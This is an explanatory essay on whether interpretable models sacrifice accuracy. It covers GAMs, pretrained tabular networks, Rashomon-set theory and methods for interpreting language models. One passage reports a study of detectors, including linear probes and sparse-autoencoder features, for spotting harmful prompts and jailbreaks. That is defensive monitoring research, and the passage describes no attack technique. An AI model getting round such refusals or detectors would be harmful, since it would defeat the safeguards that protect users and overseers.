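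The EBM makes up some of this time when the bank uses it, since it only has to add up values from its curves. With one tuned setting, it took about 0.02 seconds to predict 1,000 cases, compared with 0.09 for a tuned random forest and 0.33 for LightGBM. Training time would be a better reason to avoid interpretable models if someone had to retrain them every few minutes, or if there were so many features that searching for a sparse model took impractically long.

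### Networks that have already seen many tables

The comparisons so far mostly use models that learn from one data set at a time. A newer type of neural network first trains on a very large number of other tables. TabPFN, for example, trained on computer-generated tables. A bank using it enters the records and outcomes of past borrowers, along with the record of a new applicant. The network then predicts the applicant's outcome without adjusting its weights to the bank's data.

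According to Mindful Modeler's newsletter article *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, the first TabPFN appeared in 2022 and was a clumsy proof of concept for small data sets. The second version, released in early 2025, could handle up to 10,000 training records and made pretrained networks serious competitors. In TabArena's 2025 results, three such networks, TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT, together had the lowest error on 29 of the 51 data sets, even though two of the networks could not run on every data set.

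Their lead has grown since. In June 2026, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which republishes benchmark results, listed TabArena ratings for 36 smaller data sets. TabPFN-3 had 1642 and LightGBM 1389, which implies that TabPFN-3 wins about 81% of comparisons between the two. These ratings come from different data sets, so they can't be compared with those in the table above. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a similar win rate, about 83%, for the newer pretrained networks on another benchmark of 189 classification problems.

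Pretrained networks do less well on larger or less uniform data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models, three of them pretrained networks and none a GAM, on 142 data sets. Some of the data sets required predictions for later dates or for groups absent from the training data, such as patients in a new hospital. The pretrained networks matched or beat the other models on data with up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks did better on very large data and on new groups. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, so their finding that it loses in these cases is more credible than a favourable one would be.

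These results make it harder to claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy, at least on small data sets. Kruschel and colleagues did not test a pretrained network, so a GAM that matched every model they compared it with could still be less accurate than the best model available now. Any such claim should include the date of the comparison and the models compared. It should also include the size of any difference in accuracy, because the win rates of 81% and 83% don't show how many more cases the networks get right.

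A pretrained network is also harder to explain than a forest. The bank's forest has 500 trees, but someone can read the questions about borrowers that they contain. TabPFN's weights are the same for every user, so they contain nothing specific to the bank. Its rule for judging applicants arises only when the network processes the bank's records, and nobody has written that rule down.

### Passing the gains to a GAM

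A GAM might still benefit from the interactions such a network finds. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use TabPFN to choose which features an EBM should combine. Their program hides different combinations of a case's features from TabPFN and records how the prediction changes. If hiding income and rent together has an effect that hiding each separately doesn't account for, the two interact. The program repeats this for many cases, then trains an EBM with a term for each of the interactions it found most often.

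The final model is an EBM that learns its curves from the real outcomes, so TabPFN's mistakes affect only the choice of terms. The bank doesn't need TabPFN to make or explain decisions.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions on data sets with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten features. For numerical outcomes, their method had an average rank of 3.52, compared with 4.64 for the method EBMs normally use. For classification, the ranks were 3.05 and 3.81. But seven of the nine were versions of their approach, so a tiny difference in error could move the usual method several places. The advantage also shrank as they allowed more interactions. Nine features form only 36 possible pairs, so a few poor choices matter less in a model with room for many of them.

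They also compared complete models on data sets with numerical outcomes. The average ranks among six models, with 1 as the best, were 1.63 for TabPFN, 2.26 for an EBM with four of the chosen interactions, 3.30 for XGBoost, 4.33 for a linear model, 4.65 for another GAM with the same interactions, and 4.78 for a decision tree. The EBM ranked better on average than XGBoost, and it is still fairly readable with four interactions.

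This reverses TabArena's order, in which XGBoost was rated higher. The small data sets are a likely reason, since the restrictions that make an EBM readable also keep it from fitting noise in a few hundred records. But the comparison doesn't include an EBM that chose its interactions in the usual way, so it is unclear how much TabPFN contributed. The ranks again don't show how large the differences are. Some of the chosen interactions may also involve three features, which no single heatmap can show. Rich Caruana, who led the work on the pneumonia GAM, is one of the researchers, so an independent test would be useful.

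### When the loss is worth worrying about

For a bank that now uses a random forest, the loss from switching to an EBM is probably negligible. Compared with tuned boosted trees, the typical loss is small, at about seven extra errors per 100 in TabArena's results. It can be much larger where several features act together, as with the robot arm, or where the outcome is a number and the only acceptable readable model is a short tree or a linear formula. On small tables, pretrained networks usually win, but these win rates don't measure by how much.

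The same difference in accuracy can matter to one organisation and not to another. A model that is right one percentage point more often makes 1,000 more correct decisions a year for a lender with 100,000 applications, but only ten more for a lender with 1,000. The smaller lender may not be able to tell which model is better, since chance can easily shift a comparison on 1,000 test cases by ten cases.

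The benchmarks may also overstate how much accuracy a careful team would lose. TabArena compares models using only the features in the original data. Suppose default depends on the ratio of loan size to income. A GAM without pair terms can't represent this properly from the two separate features, but it needs only one curve if the team adds the ratio as a feature. Boosted trees can already approximate the ratio with many splits, so they have less to gain. But finding good features takes time and knowledge, and a team may miss the ones that matter.

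*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree and gradually moving to more complex models, with a GAM as an intermediate step. The bank could train a logistic model, an EBM without pairs, an EBM with a few pairs and finally boosted trees, then test all four on the same recent loans, held out from training. If the EBM gets 812 of 1,000 decisions right and the boosted trees 815, the bank would have to justify giving up a readable model for three more correct decisions, a difference that might be due to chance. If the figures are 812 and 850, it should look for an interaction the EBM has missed before deciding it needs the black box.

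## Why should a simple and accurate model exist at all?

In benchmarks, readable models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes, but the results don't explain why. A general explanation, if there is one, would let a bank judge in advance whether its own records were likely to allow a simple and accurate model. The best-developed explanation starts from Breiman's 2001 observation that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

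### Counting the good models

Let F be the class of models that the bank is willing to consider, L̂(f) the average error of model f on the training records, and f̂ the model with the lowest error. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

and the Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set. Suppose the bank considers 1,000 scorecards, and the best one misclassifies 20% of past borrowers. With θ = 0.02, the Rashomon set contains every scorecard that misclassifies at most 22%. If there are 50 of them, the ratio is 5%. Where a class has infinitely many models, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, compare volumes instead of counting.

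A high ratio doesn't mean the models are accurate. If the only model in a class is "approve everyone", the ratio is 100% no matter how many borrowers default.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some researchers define the set by fit to the training data and others by performance on new data. The difference matters if F contains a tree with thousands of leaves, which can fit the training records almost perfectly and predict badly. If the set is defined by training fit, that tree's tiny training error would exclude better models. For a single model chosen before seeing the training records, training error and error on new data are usually close. With 4,000 records, the chance that the model's error on new borrowers is more than two percentage points above its training error is at most about 4%. This guarantee doesn't cover a model that the bank picked because it fitted the training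 records best.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on credit histories released by the US scoring company FICO. A random forest predicted 69.7% of new cases correctly, and the other six models predicted 72.0% to 73.8% correctly. The table shows how much the error of four of the models rose when the researchers shuffled the values of one feature.

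| Model | Accuracy | Shuffling an outside risk score | Shuffling recent credit inquiries | Shuffling share of credit limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies are close enough that chance could explain their order, but the models rely on different features. The additive model, which combines several small scores into one, is readable. A single tree with seven leaves is also readable, and it got about 72% right. FICO released these data for a competition whose organisers had thought that no accurate and readable model of the data existed.

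### From many good models to a simple one

Let F₂ be a complex class of models and F₁ a simpler class inside it, as scorecards are a special kind of linear model. Suppose that, over the whole population of borrowers, some simple model's error is within γ of the lowest error of any complex model. Semenova and colleagues prove that the best simple model on n training records then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ε,

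training error ≤ lowest true error in F₂ + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

With γ = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and 4,000 records, the last term is about 0.019. The bank would therefore find a simple model whose training error was no more than 3.9 percentage points above the lowest error any complex model could achieve. If F₁ is small enough, this training error is also a fair estimate of the model's error on new applicants.

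Nobody can check the starting assumption directly, because it concerns borrowers outside the records, but it is more plausible if good models are common. Suppose F₂ contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If 526 simple models were scattered among them at random, the chance that at least one was good would be above 99%. If only 0.1% were good, the same chance would require 5,156 simple models.

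Real simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. They could all be in a part of F₂ where every model is poor. The main theorem therefore replaces random scattering with three assumptions:

1. Every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
2. The loss, which is the measure of error, is smooth. If two models are within δ of each other, their losses differ by at most Kδ for some constant K.
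3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole balls of radius δ. A ball consists of all the models within δ of the one at its centre.

Suppose the loss is the difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, so K is 1. The best complex model has an average loss of 0.30, and the bank accepts any model with a loss of up to 0.33. Suppose also that each good complex model has a simple neighbour whose predicted risks differ from its own by at most two percentage points on average. A complex model with a loss of 0.31 then has a simple neighbour with a loss of at most 0.33, so that neighbour is in the Rashomon set. If there are four such complex models, each more than four points away from the others, no two of them can share a simple neighbour, so the Rashomon set contains at least four simple models.

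However, the best complex model also has a simple neighbour, with a loss of at most 0.32. In this example, a simple and accurate model would exist even if the best complex model had no rivals. The result depends mainly on the first assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Having many good models only adds more simple ones to choose from. The number of good models would matter more if only some complex models had simple neighbours, because a larger set would be more likely to include one that did, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

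Rudin and colleagues support the first assumption with a theorem that every boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree. This support is weak because the bank needs a *small* tree, and exact replacements like those of Vidal and colleagues are often much larger than the ensemble.

The second assumption can also fail if the loss counts wrong decisions, because predicted risks of 49% and 51% are close but lead to opposite decisions. Measuring the distance between two models as the share of applicants for whom their decisions differ fixes this, but then the simple models have to be close by that measure.

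Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and suggest an indirect test. If several standard methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a readable model. On all 52 data sets they examined, making the models more complex reduced the training error up to a point, after which the error levelled off and the Rashomon ratio fell. That point was often a good level of complexity to choose. Similar scores are only a hint of a large Rashomon set, though, because methods that all miss the same pattern will also score alike.

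### How noise might start the process

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that large Rashomon sets come partly from noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone repays a loan can depend on an illness or a new job that nothing in the application could predict.

Suppose one model predicts correctly for 95% of borrowers and another for 90%, and someone flips 20% of the recorded outcomes at random. The first model agrees with the record when the model and the record are both right or both wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of cases. By the same calculation, the second agrees in 74%. In general, flipping a share ρ of the outcomes multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − 2ρ. Here that is 0.6, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the bank's margin is four points, the flips bring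 the second model into the Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues describe four steps from noise to simpler models. First, noise increases the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). For the better model, it rises from 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, to 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.18.

In the second step, this makes the training error a less reliable guide to new cases. They prove an upper bound on how far the true error of any good model can exceed its training error. For a million good models with this variance and 4,000 records, the bound rises from about 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. A higher bound doesn't prove that the actual difference grows, but in their experiments on four data sets, adding noise widened the gap between training and validation accuracy for trees of a fixed depth.

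In the third step, an analyst who notices that a model does much worse on validation records than on training records will switch to a simpler class, for example by limiting the depth of the trees. In the same experiments, the tree depth that performed best in validation decreased as the noise increased.

Fourth, the Rashomon ratio is larger in the simpler class, because moving to that class removes a larger share of the bad models than of the good ones. Semenova and colleagues found this pattern on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. One is that each leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more borrowers correctly than incorrectly, so changing any leaf's prediction would make the tree too inaccurate to count as good.

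The proof for trees is less informative than it sounds. There are 16 ways to assign predictions to the leaves of a four-leaf tree and 256 ways for an eight-leaf tree. Under the assumption about leaves, at most one assignment is good for any given set of questions. But no sensible program would predict repayment at a leaf where most borrowers defaulted, so the ratio falls partly because the larger class contains many more trees that nobody would consider.

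The simple model's accuracy comes from the third step, where the analyst finds that simpler models do better on validation records. The fourth step and the earlier theorem suggest that an even simpler model might do about as well.

Noise may also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same class of models. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and found that the number of good trees generally grew. For most of the data sets, the good trees also disagreed more with one another. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental. For one type of linear model, they prove that adding noise to the features increases the Rashomon ratio, because it has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising Rashomon sets, cites theoretical work showing that finite data also inevitably leave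 several good models that nobody can tell apart.

The meaning of the smaller gap depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded the wrong outcomes, the second model is still wrong about 50 more borrowers in every 1,000, and the bad records only make the difference look smaller. If the flips represent unpredictable events in people's lives, the three-point gap is the real difference in how often the models predict what happens, and the simpler model is much easier to justify. Even then, noise alone doesn't close the gap, since the flips would have to affect 40% of outcomes to reduce it to one point. Any further advantage for the simpler model has to come from overfitting less, and that advantage shrinks as the bank collects more records.

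### Problems with little noise

Rudin concludes that the Rashomon effect removes the conflict between accuracy and simplicity if there is enough noise and simple models can approximate complex ones well. She adds that the effect may be weaker when labels have almost no noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a better model can keep reducing its errors. She includes image recognition and language in this group, and very large neural networks dominate both.

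She also claims that such networks can't improve much on noisy problems. The strong results of pretrained networks on small tables count against a claim this general, though their win rates would be compatible with it if they won by small margins.

Rudin and colleagues point out that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function produces the labels without noise. They say this is why approximating an already chosen model is usually harder than fitting real outcomes. A forest's predictions are labels of this kind, so the enormous trees needed to replace some forests are poor evidence that predicting real loans requires such a complicated model.

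Problems that lack noise can still be easy, however. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, on which almost every method does well because the digits differ clearly from one another.

Conversely, a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a simple model. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), many different neural networks can perform equally well while differing in their internal mechanisms. If all of them are enormous, having more to choose from doesn't help someone who wants a model that fits on a page. That person needs a simple model that closely approximates at least one of them.

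*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how deep a decision tree must be to approximate a target without noise. Suppose patients are healthy exactly when two measurements, plotted as a point on a graph, fall inside a circle of radius 1. If the tree's questions can use only the first measurement, then for some groups of patients no tree is accurate, however large it is. If each question can instead be which side of a chosen straight line the point is on, the tree can enclose the circle in a polygon. But the more closely patients cluster around the edge of the circle, the more sides the polygon may need.

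The problem becomes easier if there is a gap between the healthy and the sick. If no sick patient is within 0.1 of the circle, an eight-sided polygon separates the two groups perfectly. If the gap is only 0.01, it takes 23 sides.

Bressan and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently simple kinds of question, there are only three possibilities: trees can't approximate the target as accurately as desired, they can but the required accuracy sets no limit on their depth, or one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every population. It therefore looks less safe to assume that a simple model can come close, since two of the three cases give the bank no guarantee of a small tree. Even in the third, the fixed depth may be too great for anyone to read the tree. But the theorem covers every possible population, and a small tree may still be accurate for the people who apply to this bank.

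### The statistical cost of requiring interpretability

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, suppose that someone has marked certain models in a class as interpretable, and that the learning program must choose the one among these with the lowest training error. They make no assumption about how many good models there are. The chosen model's error on new cases has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any permitted model could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data.

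Restricting the class to interpretable models cannot lower the approximation error, since the best interpretable model was already in the larger class. But it can lower the estimation error, because with fewer models to choose from, there is less risk of choosing one that fits the training records by luck. The restriction improves accuracy if it lowers the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error.

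The table gives an invented example, assuming that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

| | Any model | Interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| Estimation error with 4,000 records | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Total with 4,000 records | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| Estimation error with 400,000 records | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Total with 400,000 records | 18.3% | 19.15% |

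The readable model predicts better than the black box with 4,000 records, but is almost one percentage point less accurate with 400,000. Two banks with the same kind of loans could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a readable model sacrifices accuracy.

Dziugaite and colleagues treat the Rashomon argument as one case within this framework, in which the restriction adds little approximation error compared with the estimation error it removes. Their analysis also gives a reason for Rudin's exception. If some complex model makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of records instead of its square root. A hundred times as many records would then reduce it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. An interpretable class whose best model still makes errors may not get this faster rate, so a model learned from it can be less accurate than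 one learned from the complex class, even though the interpretable class contains fewer models.

The framework requires people to decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training data. In practice, analysts often train a model and only then reject it as too hard to follow. The framework also treats every model as either interpretable or not. Bressan and colleagues relax this second assumption by measuring a tree's complexity by its depth, which lets analysts compare accuracy with depth.

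*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) builds on Dziugaite and colleagues' approach and treats accuracy and interpretability as trading off only when no model in the set of accurate models is interpretable. In that case, choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy. Whether there is a trade-off depends on the margin by which a model can fall short of the best accuracy and still count as accurate. If the best interpretable model is 0.8 points less accurate than the best model overall, there is a trade-off with a margin of half a point but not with a margin of one point.

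*Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its formal framework, for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. But the improvement may be smaller than θ, in which case both models belong to the Rashomon set. Even if a better complex model exists, a program may not be able to identify it from 4,000 records.

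### Finding a model and relying on it

A simple model can be just as hard to find. Suppose borrowers default exactly when they meet all the conditions of at least one of three rules. The rules would fit on an index card, but Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that, if a widely held belief in complexity theory is correct, no fast program can always find an accurate list of this form.

A program can quickly learn an equivalent model in a less readable form. With three rules of three conditions each, there are 27 ways to take one condition from each rule. An applicant meets at least one whole rule exactly when she meets at least one condition in each of these 27 combinations. The program isn't given the rules, so it considers every possible combination of three conditions. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 60 conditions, because each feature can be present or absent, and 216,000 combinations.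 Learning which combinations an applicant must satisfy is computationally easy, but the resulting list can be very long. Guaranteeing that the list will predict well also requires roughly 300 times as many records as the short rules would. The short rules and the long list make identical predictions, so choosing the readable model in this example doesn't reduce accuracy, but it does give up the quick way of finding a model.

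For some classes of models, programs can now find the whole Rashomon set. TreeFARMS, for example, lists every sparse decision tree whose error plus a penalty for size is close to the minimum. A published display of its results for the COMPAS records shows the 1,365 best trees. Finding the whole set takes much more computation than finding one good tree, but Rudin and colleagues report that it takes only minutes for most problems of reasonable size. The bank could then discard trees that use features it distrusts and choose among the rest. By comparing these with a black box on new cases, it could check whether an accurate tree exists instead of relying on a theoretical argument.

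A small average loss of accuracy can still be serious for some people. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a model could be wrong about an additional half of that group and still be within one percentage point of the best model's overall accuracy. In medicine, two models with the same overall error rate can also differ in how many dangerous cases they miss. The bank or hospital therefore has to check the error rates for each group and each kind of error, because a model in the Rashomon set can still do badly on either.

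The models in the set can also disagree about individuals. One tree might refuse the woman's request for €8,000 because of her late bills, while an equally accurate tree approves it because she has been in her job for three years. If the bank uses the first tree, it can tell her exactly why that tree refused her. But the refusal also depends on the bank's choice of that tree over another that was equally accurate on its records.

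## Can large neural networks be made understandable without making them worse?

Very large neural networks dominate low-noise problems such as images and text, so someone who wants an understandable model there can't simply switch to a short decision tree. They can try to interpret an existing network or train a new one whose form makes it easier to interpret.

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. They divide the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual design, the transformer, keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates these lists in a series of layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers process the information at each token with artificial neurons. The numbers a network computes as it processes a text are called its activations and, unlike its weights, they change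 with every text.

### Three features in two dimensions

A researcher might start with one neuron, collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions to store them in. (A feature here is any property that the network represents internally, such as whether a text is in French.)

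Two units give a network a plane to store information in. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of the plane, 120 degrees apart, and let each stand for one feature:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features of a text by adding their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies each coordinate of the sum by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow, then adds the products. An arrow multiplied by itself in this way gives 1, and any two different arrows give −0.5. If only A is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks set negative values to zero, which here leaves only the reading for A, so two units have stored three features.

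The method fails when features occur together. If A and B are both present, each reads only 0.5. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel out, and the result looks the same as if none were. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about three texts in 10,000. Storing an extra feature this way is therefore worthwhile when features are rare, as most of the things a text can be about presumably are.

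Reading this small network one unit at a time is misleading, because the features correspond to directions in the plane and neither unit stands for a single feature. The first unit is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it doesn't distinguish B from C. The second is positive for B, negative for C and zero for A. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, so a network can store far more features than it has dimensions, although many small overlaps can still add up.

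In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) consider superposition an expected result of training highly connected networks. They contrast these networks with decision forests, where every question is about one named feature. They also note that programs have to approximate Shapley values for a deep network.

### Separating the features again

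If features are directions, a program may be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Let x be the activation, fᵢ the strength of feature i, and dᵢ its direction. The program learns the directions, and a way to calculate the strengths from x, by minimising

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with every fᵢ at least 0

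The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, as in the lasso, so that most strengths are zero. In the example with three arrows, the point (1, 0) could be A with strength 1, or A with strength 2 plus B and C with strength 1 each, because B and C together cancel one A. Both reconstruct the point perfectly, but the total strengths are 1 and 4, so the penalty favours the simpler answer. The program finds the features without being given their meanings, and people label each one afterwards by reading the texts in which it is active.

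The penalty also makes features appear weaker than they are. If a feature's real strength is a, the program chooses the estimate f that minimises (a − f)² + λf. The best estimate is a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 appears as 0.9. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attributed several unwanted effects to the penalty and designed a variant that gave a better balance between few active features and accurate reconstruction.

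An autoencoder only reads the original network's activations, so it does not reduce the network's performance. Performance drops when researchers replace the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the network continue, because all later layers then lack whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that the missing part can matter. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to recognise when a user asks a language model for something harmful, including when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's refusals. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 other prompts with unfamiliar wording and new jailbreaks. The simplest detector, a linear model fitted directly to the activations (a linear probe), was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts.

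A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's features could not fit even the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one fitted to the original activations, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded information about harmful intent that the original activations contained.

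The team then gave this research a lower priority. They acknowledge that the network may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the linear probe combines many different clues. The test also favours the linear probe in one respect, because a probe can only look for something people have already thought of and labelled, as they had here. A probe is also a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed numbers, which doesn't explain how the network works.

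The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the training data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in their formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have learned that difference instead of the intent. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that simpler methods find such flaws about as well. It also reports that combining autoencoders with ordinary detectors brought no consistent improvement over combining ordinary detectors alone.

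Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's results against one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The figure may differ for real activations, which may be easier or harder to separate. But the result shows that an autoencoder can produce a long list of features that omits most of the true ones.

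### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

A list of features doesn't explain how they work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic to trace the steps between them. It uses a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but imitates what the MLP layers do instead of copying an activation. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If y is the real output of a layer's neurons and ŷ the imitation, training minimises

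Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · w · a)

The first sum is over the layers and the second over the features. Here a is how active a feature is, w measures the size of its effect, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises at first and then levels off at 1. Once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger barely increases the penalty, so this penalty should distort strong features less than the simpler one does.

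Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP neurons in a small 18-layer test model with these features. The best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts the original got wrong and easy prompts, where it was more than 80% confident. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, but nobody would use such a replacement instead of the original.

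To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding whatever the transcoder missed as error terms and copying the original model's attention patterns. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. The researchers then draw a graph of how much each feature contributes to the others. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program removes about 90% of the graph's nodes, the points that the connections join, while keeping about 80% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, and people group them by hand.

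Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. The graph contained features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions, between those for Dallas and those for Austin. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

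The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model now answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the answer changed in the model people actually use.

In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which other symptom to check for in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disease. They stress that this was a textbook case and that other medical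 prompts produced more complicated graphs.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this estimate is informal because they judged for themselves what counted as insight. Even in those cases, they say, the method captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also leave out a large part of the computation, since they show what information moved between tokens but not why the attention layers moved it.

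### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a different way to look for concepts, called the Jacobian lens. It looks for the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The name comes from the Jacobian, a mathematical term for a table of rates of change.

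For each layer, a program calculates how a tiny change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. It averages these rates over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J. For a new activation h, the score of every token is, apart from a rescaling step,

W J h

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. Suppose a push of 0.1 in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 on average. An activation that extends two units in that direction then gets six points for "spider". The averaging is meant to find concepts the model could put into words in many contexts, and not just those that affect one particular text.

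Researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

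Gurnee and colleagues also found that usually no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and that together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations. But these directions had a large influence on the answers, at least for the kind of question tested. In 90 questions, the researchers split the network's representation of the unspoken step into the part that the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the first part produced the intended answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also held the first part fixed.

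Other results show that the lens is easy to misread. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in both tasks, so someone who looked only at the words would have wrongly concluded that the continuation depended on it. The experiment used just eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was clear.

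The exchanges also fail fairly often. When the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as a country's capital or language, they got the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The lens also only works for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The researchers work for Anthropic, which made the models, so tests by others on different models would be valuable.

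### Partial views of networks and forests

Like reading a few trees of the bank's forest, these methods give a partial view of how a model decides. But a loan officer who has read 20 of the 500 trees knows that 480 remain, that each has one vote, and that the path through a tree is exactly how that tree decides. Researchers who have labelled some of a network's features don't know how many others there are. The features also come from a second model that may be wrong, and the error terms have no interpretation.

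A network can be harder to read than a forest in its smallest parts and still, for some prompts, have a better explanation in terms that people use. Researchers found intermediate steps in the network, such as Texas and the spider, and could change the answer by replacing one of them. The forest has no such steps between its questions and its final vote.

Like other post-hoc explanations, these methods leave the network's performance unchanged, but people understand only some of its answers, and only in part.

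### Networks built around concepts or examples

Designers can instead try to make a network understandable from the start. Equally accurate networks can have different internal mechanisms, so it seems possible that training could favour one that people can understand.

A concept bottleneck makes a network base its decision on concepts that people have chosen. For example, a network that identifies birds would first estimate whether the bird in a photograph has each of 50 traits, such as a yellow breast or a curved beak. A second, simple model would then choose the species from these 50 estimates alone. If the network wrongly detects a curved beak, a birdwatcher can correct that estimate and see whether the species changes.

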